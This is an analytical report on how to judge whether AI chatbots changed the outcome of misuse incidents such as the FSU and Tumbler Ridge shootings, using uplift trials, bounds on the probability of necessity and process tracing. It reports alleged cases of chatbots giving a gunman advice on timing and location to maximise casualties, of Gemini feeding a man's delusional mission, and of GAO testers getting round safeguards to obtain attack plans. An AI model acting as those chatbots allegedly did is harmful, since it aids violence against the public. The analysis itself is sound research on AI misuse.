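CyberScoop reports that the FSU gunman's prompts indicate he used the chatbot to justify his violent thoughts and to learn how to operate the guns. State authorities say it also gave him information about the time and place on campus that would produce the most victims (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). IBTimes UK's *'If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges'*, which covers a lawsuit, reports that on the morning of the attack he asked about the legal process and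 the sentence he would face.

Each kind of answer could have affected a different aspect of the outcome, and each has its own rival explanation.

| What he asked about | What the answers could have changed | Rival explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| His violent thoughts | Whether the attack happened | He had already decided | Notes or messages from before the chats |
| Operating the guns | Whether it happened, and the toll | He already knew, or would have learned elsewhere | His training, and any failed attempts |
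| Time and place | The timing and the toll | A student knows when his campus is busy | An earlier plan for another time or place |
| Legal consequences | Whether it happened, if an answer could have deterred him | Nothing would have stopped him by then | What he did between the answer and the attack |

The answers about guns matter most if he couldn't have used the weapons without them. There is some reason to doubt that, because the county sheriff said after the shooting that the suspect had taken part in several training programmes run by the sheriff's office. Those programmes may not have covered these guns, and his asking suggests a gap in his knowledge, as it did with the man behind the Las Vegas explosion. But gunmen rarely need expert help. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of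 terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that low-tech methods are attractive because they are dependable. Whether or not this shooting was terrorism, attacks like it were common long before chatbots, so an analyst should start with a fairly low probability that this gunman needed one.

The answers about time and place could have raised the toll even if he would have attacked anyway. Suppose investigators find that he struck at the time and place the chatbot named. With invented figures, the probability of that match might be 0.9 if the answer determined his choice and 0.5 if he chose for himself, because students tend to know when their own campus is crowded. That likelihood ratio of 1.8 would raise the probability that the answer determined his choice from a prior of 0.30 to 0.44. An earlier note planning the attack for a quiet evening would be far more informative. If he changed the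 plan to a busy hour right after the chat, the answer very probably changed the timing, and the analyst could then ask how many people would have been there on the evening he first chose.

The conversations about his violent thoughts are the hardest to judge. A search engine can supply facts about a gun, but it can't take a troubled man's side in a conversation, so the argument that he could have found the same thing elsewhere is much weaker here. Without the chatbot, he might have found an online forum that encouraged him or a friend who talked him out of it. But people already drawn to violence are the most likely to seek agreement, so even a long series of sympathetic answers may reflect his resolve without having strengthened it. Showing that the chatbot strengthened it would require evidence that his plans became firmer after particular exchanges.

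An OpenAI spokesman called the shooting a tragedy but said "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". The company maintains that the chatbot merely provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). This is mainly an argument about blame. Correct information can help a gunman at least as much as incorrect information, so an answer's accuracy doesn't show that it made no difference. OpenAI would have a stronger causal argument if it could show that the gunman already knew what ChatGPT told him, or had settled the time and place before he asked.

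Public evidence shows that he used ChatGPT while preparing, but it gives little reason to think the shooting would not have happened without it. It is more plausible that ChatGPT affected the timing or the number of casualties, and comparing the full chats with his earlier plans could probably settle whether it did.

### Tumbler Ridge and the call to the police

In February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided against it. After the shooting, the company said the attacker had opened a second account.

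People who say that OpenAI "caused" this shooting may mean that ChatGPT's answers helped the attacker, or that the company let the attack go ahead by not contacting the police. These claims need different baselines. The baseline for the first is the same attacker getting nothing useful from ChatGPT. For the second, it is the same chats, but with someone at OpenAI contacting the police in June 2025.

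Either claim can be true without the other. Someone who only describes violent fantasies to a chatbot may get no practical help but still give a clear warning, while someone who asks a series of harmless-looking questions may get real help without giving anyone a reason to call the police. So evidence that ChatGPT taught the attacker nothing would not justify OpenAI's decision, and alarming chats would not show that ChatGPT was useful to the attacker.

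To judge whether the chatbot's answers changed the outcome, an analyst would need the chats from both accounts and a record of what the attacker did afterwards. To judge whether reporting the chats to police would have changed it, the analyst would need to know how police would have responded. Police said that they had visited the attacker's home more than once over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. They may already have known about the danger, in which case one more report might have changed nothing. But given that history, a report of violent chats might have worried officers more than the same report about a stranger.

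The claim about silence also depends on a chain of events that never happened. Suppose a call had a 0.9 chance of reaching the right officers, who then had a 0.7 chance of looking into it. Suppose their investigation had a 0.4 chance of leading to something lasting, such as the removal of guns or effective treatment, which in turn had a 0.5 chance of preventing an attack eight months later. Multiplied together, these give a call about a 13% chance of preventing the shooting. The numbers are invented, and someone who knows the local police might defend much higher ones. But a call can be clearly worth making even if the attack would probably have happened anyway, because a 13% chance of saving several lives is valuable.

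OpenAI banned the first account in June 2025, but the second account suggests that the ban caused a delay at most. A company that counts banned accounts as prevented harm would badly misjudge this case.

### What courts ask about causation

The widow of a man killed in the Florida State shooting sued OpenAI in May 2026, and families of Tumbler Ridge victims have also sued the company. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over alleged shortcomings of its chatbot. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* says the state accuses the company of failing to warn users and of aiding and abetting mass shooters. Florida had already opened a separate criminal investigation after the Florida State shooting. The complaints' descriptions of ChatGPT's conduct are allegations.

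A negligence claimant normally has to pass the but-for test by showing that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's negligence. Florida's Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *Gooding v. University Hospital Building* (1984). A man had died in hospital after staff failed to diagnose a ruptured artery. His widow lost because her evidence did not show that he would more likely than not have survived with proper care. Under a rule like that, a company whose silence deprived the victims of a 13% chance of safety would win on causation, however careless it had been.

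Courts also use a "substantial factor" test, under which a defendant's conduct counts as a cause if it contributed enough to the harm. Judges developed it partly for overdetermined harms, such as the destruction of a house by two fires when either would have been enough. Some courts now apply it more loosely, to conduct that played a significant part in the harm. A jury could find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the Florida State shooting in this looser sense even if the gunman's use of it was incidental and he would have done the same thing without it.

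Criminal liability for aiding and abetting depends even less on whether the help changed the outcome. Someone who knowingly helps with a crime can usually be guilty even if the offender would have managed without the help. The helper's knowledge or intent matters much more, and both concepts are difficult to apply to a chatbot.

A defendant can also blame the attacker. Courts traditionally treated a third party's deliberate crime as a *superseding cause*, which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. An exception applies when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct negligent. A hotel that ignores a broken lock can't easily escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was there to keep burglars out. A claimant suing a developer can argue that safeguards exist to prevent violent misuse, so an attack isn't a superseding cause. The developer can reply that it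 couldn't have foreseen a shooting from questions that thousands of harmless people also ask.

This argument is about how far liability should extend. A judge could accept that the shooting would not have happened without the chatbot and still dismiss the case because the gunman's crime was a superseding cause. A judge could also dismiss the claim that OpenAI should have called the police on the ground that it had no legal duty to, without considering what the police would have done. Analysts who use court rulings as evidence should therefore check which element of the claim the court decided. A dismissal may provide no evidence about whether AI changed the outcome, and a settlement almost never provides any.

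### Plots that never became attacks

When police arrest someone before an attack, there is no harm to explain. The analyst can instead ask how far the plan had advanced by the arrest, and how far it would have advanced by then without AI. It also helps to estimate how likely the plan was to succeed if nobody had intervened, because AI can speed up a plan that would have failed anyway.

Suppose a man wants to burn down a competitor's warehouse. Without AI, he has a 0.8 chance of working out when the building is empty, a 0.3 chance of finding the helper he needs, and a 0.5 chance of getting inside unnoticed, so his plan has a 12% chance of success. If a chatbot helps with his research and raises the first chance to 0.95, the total rises only to about 14%. If it instead writes messages persuasive enough to double his chance of finding a helper to 0.6, the total rises to 24%. AI's help matters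 most at the step where the plan is most likely to fail. Police may find hundreds of chats about the research and two about the helper, but the number of chats is a poor guide to which ones mattered.

How far a plot got also depends on when the police intervened. If they arrest a suspect while he is still looking for a helper, they can't observe whether he would have found one. If an undercover officer poses as the helper, the plan goes further than the suspect could have taken it alone, and an analyst shouldn't credit that progress to the AI. If the chatbot's developer noticed his questions and told the police, using AI made him less likely to succeed than if he had used a library book.

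AI may also contribute to a person's motive. Ingram recounts the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida. According to a lawsuit by his father, Gavalas came to believe that Google's Gemini was conscious, in love with him and held captive by federal agents. In September 2025 he drove 90 minutes, armed, to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that he thought was carrying a robot body for Gemini. The lawsuit alleges that his task was to stage a catastrophic accident. No truck came, and three days later he died by suicide. Google says that Gemini repeatedly told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line. Nobody has proved the allegations in court.

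The plan was far along, since he had weapons and was waiting at the site. It could not have succeeded as described because there was no truck to intercept, but he was a danger to anyone he might have mistaken for part of the convoy.

The usual argument that a user could have found the same information on the web hardly applies to Gavalas, because the claim is that the chatbot gave him the mission itself. Ingram stresses that he had no recruiter, forum or named ideology. The strongest rival explanation is that he was in a crisis, in the middle of a divorce, and would have developed some dangerous belief without Gemini. The lawsuit says he was using Gemini for shopping lists and travel plans two months earlier, which fits both explanations.

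Dated logs could help separate them. If the captive machine and the truck first appear in his messages, and Gemini's replies only went along with them, the belief probably began with him, though the chatbot may still have strengthened it. If they first appear in Gemini's messages, this mission almost certainly came from the chatbot. An analyst would still have to specify which outcome is at issue. A man in crisis might have come to harm that autumn without any chatbot, but it is very hard to see what else would have sent him to that storage facility that night.

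## What can controlled uplift studies say about a single incident?

A *controlled uplift study* gives some people AI, withholds it from similar people, and compares how well they do the same task. None of the documented attacks has a comparison like that, and applying a trial's results to a single attack requires several assumptions, most of which the trial can't test. For example, if AI doubles the success rate in a trial, an analyst needs those assumptions to conclude that there was a 50% chance that an offender who succeeded with AI would have failed without it.

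### Effects of causes and causes of effects

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) separates two problems that statisticians often treat as one. The first, *effects of causes*, is to work out what an action is likely to do, such as how much a drug raises the risk of a disease. The second, *causes of effects*, is to work out whether an action caused something that has already happened to one person.

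Their main example is a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and also that it had caused theirs. The court found no adequate evidence that the three lower doses can cause diabetes, but was willing to consider the claim for the highest dose. In the two cases chosen for closer attention, it ruled that neither woman could show that Lipitor had caused her diabetes.

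One of those two women, Juanita, took the highest dose for three years and developed diabetes. Before she started, she could have used good data on similar patients to estimate how much the drug would change her risk. Once she had diabetes, the only open question was whether the drug had caused it, and nobody can observe the same woman both with and without the drug.

A trial of AI studies the effects of causes, such as how much access to a model changes results on average. That average can help a developer decide whether to release a model, because the decision affects many people. A misuse incident raises a question about the causes of effects, namely whether AI changed the outcome in that particular case, and even a perfect trial may not answer it.

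### One average, several explanations

Suppose researchers ask volunteers to forge accounts that will pass a mock bank's check. Of those with a chatbot, 40% succeed, compared with 30% of those without one. The table shows two ways this result could happen, per 100 people.

| | AI only ever helps | AI helps some people and harms others |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed with or without AI | 30 | 0 |
| Succeed only with AI | 10 | 40 |
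| Succeed only without AI | 0 | 30 |
| Fail with or without AI | 60 | 30 |
| Share of successful AI users who needed it | 25% | 100% |

Both columns produce the same trial results, so the success rates alone can't rule out the right-hand column or any case between the two. The right-hand column is extreme, since the chatbot would have to persuade every capable forger to ruin good accounts.

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) make the same point in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, using the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. If the medicine never harms anyone, there is a one in two chance that a healthy child who took it is healthy because of it. If it helps two in three children and harms the rest, every healthy child who took it is healthy because of it.

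A third possibility is that AI helps everyone a little, raising each person's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.40. Even then, the probability that a successful forger needed AI depends on whether their luck would have been the same without it. Suppose luck means getting a careless clerk. If the forger would have had the same clerk without AI, the probability is again 25%. If the clerk would have been a new random draw, it is 70%.

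Dawid and Musio call the choice of what to keep the same in the imagined world "a matter of imagination rather than science", and argue that the choice should suit the question. When American states sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, a company could reply that smokers die early, which saves the state money. Courts have usually refused to hear this defence, and have compared reality with a world in which people live just as long but in better health. For a misuse incident, it seems reasonable to keep the same any chance events that the AI couldn't have affected, such as which clerk was on duty.

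### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The work used a harmless virus.

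Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

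The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so the trial gave no evidence that AI helped people finish.

The trial gave little evidence against that either, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 tracked steps, more of its members reached the step. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate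 on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

They describe most earlier studies with human participants as tests of planning or finding information. The few hands-on studies were short, very small, or both. For instance, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared employees who had an AI model with others who had only the internet, partly to learn how to run such studies.

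The trial is also a reason to be careful with testimony. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Experts and skilled forecasters also wrongly predicted that AI would raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%. An offender who honestly says "I could never have done it without the chatbot" may be just as mistaken.

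### The probability of necessity

The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the AI, given that the offender used the AI and the outcome happened. Among the forgers, it is the share of successful AI users who would have failed without the chatbot. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the tightest limits that trial data can place on it without further assumptions.

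Let p1 be the success rate with AI and p0 the success rate without it. Let h be the share of people whom AI harms, meaning that they would have succeeded without it but fail with it. People who succeed with AI either would have succeeded anyway or needed it. People who succeed without AI either would also have succeeded with it or belong to h. Subtracting one rate from the other shows that the share who needed AI is p1 − p0 + h, so:

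probability of necessity = (p1 − p0 + h) / p1

A trial measures p1 and p0 but not h. The smallest possible h gives the lower bound. The largest possible h gives the upper bound, because AI can't harm more people than would have succeeded without it, or more than fail with it:

- lower bound = max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1)
- upper bound = min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

For the forgers, these are 0.25 and 1, matching the two columns of the earlier table. The next table applies the formulas to the trial by Hong and colleagues. Its last column shows how far chance could move the lower bound, based on their 95% confidence intervals for the ratio of the two success rates.

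| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Bounds on the probability of necessity | Lower bound, allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.62 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.38 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.41 |
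| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.35 to 1 | 0 to 0.70 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.37 to 1 | 0 to 0.77 |

For the main outcome, the bounds on the probability that a successful AI user needed the AI run from 0 to 1, so the trial doesn't narrow it at all. Judging by the internet group, about five of the 77 people with AI would have finished without it. Those five may include all four who did finish, in which case none of the four needed AI. Or the four may be different people who finished only because they had AI, while the five failed because they had it.

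For growing cells, the bounds are 0.20 and 0.65. More than half of the internet group succeeded, so some of the people who succeeded with AI must have been able to succeed without it. An analyst could therefore reject the claim that anyone who grew cells with help from AI almost certainly needed it, at least for people and models like those in the trial.

Those bounds treat the measured rates as exact. The confidence interval for the ratio includes 1, so the true lower bound may be 0. The upper bound is also uncertain. True rates of 65% and 60% would give bounds of 0.08 and 0.62, while 75% and 50% would give 0.33 and 0.67, and both pairs of rates are consistent with the trial. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, describe this kind of result as an uncertain interval that contains a probability.

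Hong and colleagues also analysed the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025), which would narrow the bounds to 0.22 and 0.47. But participants already knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep coming. If AI kept some struggling participants from giving up, the people who stayed in each group are no longer comparable. Similar numbers left both groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each one.

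Lawyers know the lower bound as 1 − 1/R, where R is the ratio of the two rates. If an exposure more than doubles a risk, the probability of necessity is above 0.5, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Courts have often used doubling as a threshold, and Tian and Pearl call this conservative. A ratio below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below 0.5. The ratio for growing cells is only 1.25, but the probability could be as high as 0.65, so a developer couldn't cite that ratio as proof that its model probably made no difference.

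All of this assumes that the offender used AI. If an analyst is only 80% sure of that, Dawid, Musio and Fienberg's method multiplies the probability by 0.8, so a range of 0.20 to 0.65 would become 0.16 to 0.52.

### If AI never makes anyone fail

The bounds shrink to one number if AI never turns a success into a failure. This assumption is called *monotonicity*, and it sets h to zero, or in the formula:

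probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) / p1

For growing cells, the formula then gives 0.20. For the main outcome, it gives a negative number, which is impossible for a probability. If monotonicity holds, the AI group did worse only by chance, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.62. So the assumption removes the uncertainty about h but not the uncertainty from the trial's small size.

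Monotonicity is a less plausible assumption for a chatbot than for a poison. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024), which develops ways to estimate this probability, notes that the assumption may not hold in practice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate as people without it. Slightly fewer people with AI completed the DNA task. That difference could easily be chance, but it is also consistent with bad advice having misled a few people who could have completed the task alone.

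Outside a laboratory, AI can also make an offender fail by leading the police to him.

If monotonicity fails, the probability of necessity goes up. Suppose AI caused 10% of the participants to fail at growing cells when they would otherwise have succeeded. The probability of necessity would then be about 0.34 instead of 0.20. It rises because the trial fixes AI's average effect, so for every participant AI caused to fail, there must be another who succeeded only because of it. Assuming monotonicity therefore gives the lowest probability consistent with the data, which favors a developer over a victim in court.

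### Offenders choose to use AI

Trials assign AI access at random, but offenders choose whether to use AI, and that choice may reveal something about them. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg discuss a woman whose headache goes away after she takes aspirin. If she takes aspirin only for her worst headaches, taking it suggests that this headache was a bad one, and the recovery rates from a trial no longer apply to her. Similarly, a forger who opens a chatbot only when he is stuck probably has a worse chance of succeeding without it than the average volunteer, while a forger who uses every available tool because he is thorough may have a better one.

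They set out three conditions for applying a trial's results to one person. First, the groups in the trial must be comparable, which randomisation normally ensures. Second, the analyst must know enough about the person that learning he chose to use AI would not change the estimate of how he would have done. Third, the person must be comparable with the trial participants who share his known characteristics. The second condition is especially hard to satisfy for an offender the analyst has never met.

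Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how badly a trial can mislead when people choose their own treatment. The lawsuit concerns a man who chose to take a drug and died. The table gives deaths per 1,000 patients.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, where chance decided | 16 | 14 |
| Ordinary life, where patients decided | 2 | 28 |

From the trial alone, the lower bound on the probability that the drug was necessary for the death is (16 − 14)/16, or about 0.13. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of the 2,000 patients in ordinary life would have died if none had taken it. The patients who avoided the drug account for all 28 of those deaths, so no one who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both of the users who died, and the probability of necessity is 1.

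Tian and Pearl made up these numbers, but their method can be used on real data. To apply it to a fraud case, an analyst would need to know how many people attempted a similar fraud with and without AI, and how many in each group succeeded. Police seldom hear about failed attempts, and a developer sees only its own users. Until someone collects these figures, an analyst can only guess whether an offender's choice to use AI makes the trial's estimate too high or too low.

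### What has to match

An analyst should compare the trial with the incident on at least six points.

| What has to match | In the trial by Hong and colleagues | How an incident may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Novices, mostly undergraduates | The offender has training or a skilled accomplice |
| Model version | Leading models of mid-2025 | The model is newer, or an older one without safeguards |
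| Task | Separate tasks in an equipped laboratory | The offender must find materials, money and a place to work, and combine the steps |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | The offender has one evening, or several years |
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study | The offender is desperate, fanatical or afraid of arrest |
| Baseline | The internet, without AI or advice from other people | The offender could have asked a friend or used another model |

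The versions of the models tested are probably the biggest obstacle to applying this trial to a recent incident. AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2025, and a trial that takes months to run and analyse will usually be out of date when it appears. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the study, which participants could then use. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

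The trial's baseline also differs from the offender's situation. To keep the internet group free of AI, the researchers had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display, but an offender who lost access to a chatbot would still see them. The baseline is therefore close to a world with no AI at all, and it doesn't fit a case in which one company's model refuses and the offender turns to another.

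The trial measured the effect of having access to AI, which differs from the effect of using it. Some participants barely used the models, and two left the study without using them at all, but all of them were counted in the AI group. The offender in a misuse incident, by definition, used AI, so the trial may understate the effect of use. Hong and colleagues checked for this in the cell-growing task, but the difference in success between heavier and lighter users was small enough to be chance.

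A trial that doesn't match the incident is still useful if the analyst can say whether the mismatch makes it overstate or understate AI's effect. For example, the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, but the offender may have had to find his own. If he did and AI is good at helping with that search, the trial understates how much AI helped him. If AI doesn't help with the search and most people fail at that stage, the trial overstates it.

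### Using a trial and a traced case together

A well-matched trial can supply the prior probability that a Bayesian analysis of one case needs. If the trial puts that probability between 0.20 and 0.65, the analyst can run the calculation with each bound. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the AI explanation raises the probability to between 0.67 and 0.94. A failed hoop test with a ratio of 0.1 lowers it to between 0.02 and 0.16, so in this example one good clue from the case does more to settle the question than the whole trial.

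The probability of necessity is defined for people who used AI and succeeded, so an analyst who starts from it cannot count either fact again as evidence.

Trials can also supply the general knowledge behind a hoop test. In the trial, 42 of the 76 novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, so an offender's lack of laboratory training is weak evidence that they needed AI for this task. Before the trial, it would have seemed like stronger evidence, because people traditionally learn the skill from a mentor. Only five of the internet group completed all three core tasks, so an untrained person who did so probably had some unusual advantage. The result for the AI group gives no reason to think that the advantage was a mid-2025 chatbot.

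Trial records could also improve smoking-gun tests. Hong and colleagues kept chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks. Researchers could look through these for mistakes that chatbots often make, then count how often people without a chatbot made the same mistakes, a rate that analysts now have to guess.

A trial is far more useful for a single case if its results are broken down by the characteristics that matter. In the forgery example, suppose that half of the volunteers were trained bookkeepers. They succeed 60% of the time with or without the chatbot. The untrained half never succeed without it and succeed 20% of the time with it. The overall rates are still 40% and 30%, but the bounds for an individual forger now depend on training:

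- Training unknown: 0.25 to 1
- Untrained: exactly 1
- Trained: 0 to 0.67

So the same trial could support opposite verdicts on two forgers if investigators learn that only one of them had studied bookkeeping. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences in the cell-growing task by experience in biology, experience with AI and reasoning ability, and found none. But all their participants were novices, so the trial couldn't show how AI affects experts.

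Even detailed knowledge of the steps between cause and outcome can leave much uncertainty about whether the cause was necessary. Dawid and colleagues return to the medicine that raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, where the trial alone puts the probability of necessity between 0.5 and 1. If researchers know exactly how the medicine works through a series of similar steps, and see that every step happened in one child, the bounds may narrow only to 0.58 and 1, even with an unlimited number of steps. The best case involves a single step. If a prescription is the only way to get the medicine, and the medicine cures every child who would otherwise be ill, then learning that the child took it puts the probability at exactly two thirds. It can't be higher because the child might have recovered anyway.

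Evidence that a step did not happen can bring the probability of causation down to 0. Dawid and colleagues conclude that evidence about intermediate steps can support hoop tests but not smoking-gun tests. Their result applies when the analyst knows only which steps took place and how often one step leads to the next. A mistake copied from a chatbot's answer is more detailed evidence, so it can still be smoking-gun evidence of where the offender got his material. An investigator with limited time would usually do better to find out how skilled the offender was than to confirm one more step in a long chain. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds on the probability another way, by adding what is known about how the causes in a case are connected.

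Researchers can also use traced cases to find effects that no trial has tested. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants couldn't contact anyone for help. In Nigeria, a chatbot's answer may have persuaded a commander to continue a deadly training exercise, and one of the hackers in Talos's logs switched to another model after the first one refused. A trial that pays people to attend and gives them a fixed set of models would miss both effects. Researchers could test one of these effects in a new trial, for instance by giving some participants a model that refuses and recording what they do next.

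### Tests without a comparison group

In many published tests of AI misuse, researchers put harmful requests to a model and judge the answers without running a controlled trial. These tests measure what a model will supply but can't show what difference the answers would make to anyone.

Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts, drawn from real terrorist uses, to 27 leading models and found that around a third of the responses gave "usable uplift" beyond what someone could easily find. This "uplift" is a judgement about the text of the answers, since nobody attempted a task with or without them. A response can look useful to an expert and still confuse a novice, as the laboratory participants found. But the test may also understate what people can get, because each prompt was a single question, while real users can ask follow-up questions until they understand.

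*Guardrails Under Test*, which reports the pilot run of the same benchmark, separates a model's capability from its guardrails. Capability limits how much help the model could give and guardrails determine how much of that help it will give, but neither determines what a person does with the answer.

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks publicly known cases of terrorism and mass violence in which AI gave practical help. It has found over 30 and links them to more than 70 deaths. We don't know how many of those people would have died anyway, and finding out would require tracing each case.

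The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, ran covert tests in spring 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that GAO staff got information for feasible attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each system's safeguards reacted, but the staff got round them with common techniques. GAO then checked the attack plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

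These tests are good evidence that the safeguards of four widely used systems were inadequate at the time. GAO goes further, saying that although the information "wasn't new", the systems turned it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". Each system took less than 12 hours in the tests, but GAO's public summary mentions no team that tried to produce the same plans without AI, so the weeks or months appear to be an estimate. That estimate may well be right, but Hong and colleagues' forecasters also had a reasonable-sounding estimate of what AI would add. GAO could test its estimate by giving a second team the same assignment and only a search engine.

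Even if a study proved that AI shortened planning by several weeks, that would be a finding about professional investigators. A real attacker might spend a year planning anyway, or might fail later because they lacked nerve or materials.

Controlled uplift studies work best for a single incident as a hoop test of whether the model could have given the offender a usable answer. If the version the offender used refuses a certain kind of request however people phrase it, the claim that it helped the offender with such a request becomes doubtful.

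A test of many models also helps in choosing a baseline. Suppose an offender got his answer from one company's chatbot, and 20 of the 27 models in a benchmark would have answered the same question. Removing that chatbot would probably have changed little, provided the offender knew about the others and was willing to try them. If only his chatbot would have answered, its developer can't argue that he would have got the same help from a competitor.

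## How should verdicts be reached, reported and compared across incidents?

Two analysts can reach different verdicts from the same chat logs and trial results if one asks whether a fraud would have happened at all without AI and the other asks whether it would have happened as soon. A written procedure exposes such differences early. *Process-Tracing Research Designs* (Ricks and Liu, 2018) gives students a seven-step checklist that suits misuse incidents with some changes.

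In Ricks and Liu's procedure, the researcher writes down the main explanation and its rivals, builds a timeline, and draws a graph of how the supposed cause led to the outcome. At each point on the graph, the researcher identifies what else could have happened and what would have followed. The researcher looks for evidence only after completing these steps, first for the main explanation and then for the rivals. Ricks and Liu present this as groundwork for Bennett and Checkel's best practices, which include being equally tough on every explanation.

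### A procedure for one incident

For a misuse incident, the steps could be:

1. Fix the outcome and the counterfactual baseline.
2. Write down the rival explanations, including any that could be true alongside the AI explanation.
3. Draw up a timeline that starts before the actor used AI.
4. Mark each point where events could have gone differently, and work out what would have followed.
5. State what evidence each explanation predicts, and how probable that evidence is, before looking for it.
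6. Search equally hard for each explanation's evidence, and grade what turns up.
7. Have a second analyst repeat the work without seeing the first verdict.
8. Publish the verdict together with the evidence that would reverse it.

Ricks and Liu advise starting a timeline when the supposed cause first appears, but this timeline starts earlier. In the loan fraud, their starting point would be the company owner's first chat with the chatbot. If he had forged accounts two years before that, their timeline would leave out the forgery, which is some of the best evidence of what he could do alone.

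The fourth step sometimes ends the inquiry early. Ricks and Liu argue that if no other outcome was plausible at some point, nobody had a real choice and process tracing adds little. If the bank's software approved any application from an existing customer, better accounts couldn't have changed the decision. Ricks and Liu also warn that a counterfactual can guide what evidence to collect but isn't evidence itself. The claim "He would have found it on the web" is therefore a reason to check his search history.

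The first five steps are meant to be finished before any data collection. An analyst of a misuse incident can rarely do that, because there is usually no case until someone has found the chats. The analyst can still predict what will be in evidence that nobody has opened. Before reading the bank's file, for example, the analyst might write that the loan officer's notes have a 0.8 chance of mentioning the accounts if the owner needed the AI, and a 0.3 chance if he didn't.

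For the seventh step, *Deviant Machines* is a useful model. One of its two authors coded every incident, and the other coded them independently and recorded the results before the two discussed their disagreements. In the loan fraud, suppose the first analyst gives the owner's success right after the chatbot's suggestion a likelihood ratio of 8, and the second gives it 3. With a prior of 0.30 and the earlier ratio of 1.9 for his lack of skill, their probabilities are 0.87 and 0.71, so both conclude that he probably needed the AI. With a prior of 0.10, the probabilities are 0.63 and 0.39, and the analysts disagree. They should report that disagreement, because averaging the two figures would hide it.

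The last step should name specific evidence. For the owner, this might be a draft that predates his first chat and passes the bank's check.

### Errors the procedure guards against

Hindsight affects how analysts grade evidence as well as the verdict they reach. Once an analyst knows that the loan officer's notes don't mention the accounts, it is easy to decide that loan officers seldom write such things down. An analyst who had already recorded a 0.8 probability that the notes would mention the accounts if the AI explanation were true has to count the omission against that explanation, or explain why they changed the estimate.

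People can also mistake a plausible story for proof that AI changed the outcome. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) covers the deadly explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. According to the article's summary, an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, and according to the photo caption, the attack had "received AI assistance". The research may have helped, but the order of events can't establish that. The OECD's incident monitor draws a similarly unsupported conclusion in *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), which calls AI's role "pivotal" because it supplied information that facilitated the harm. Someone with another source of the same information could have caused the same harm.

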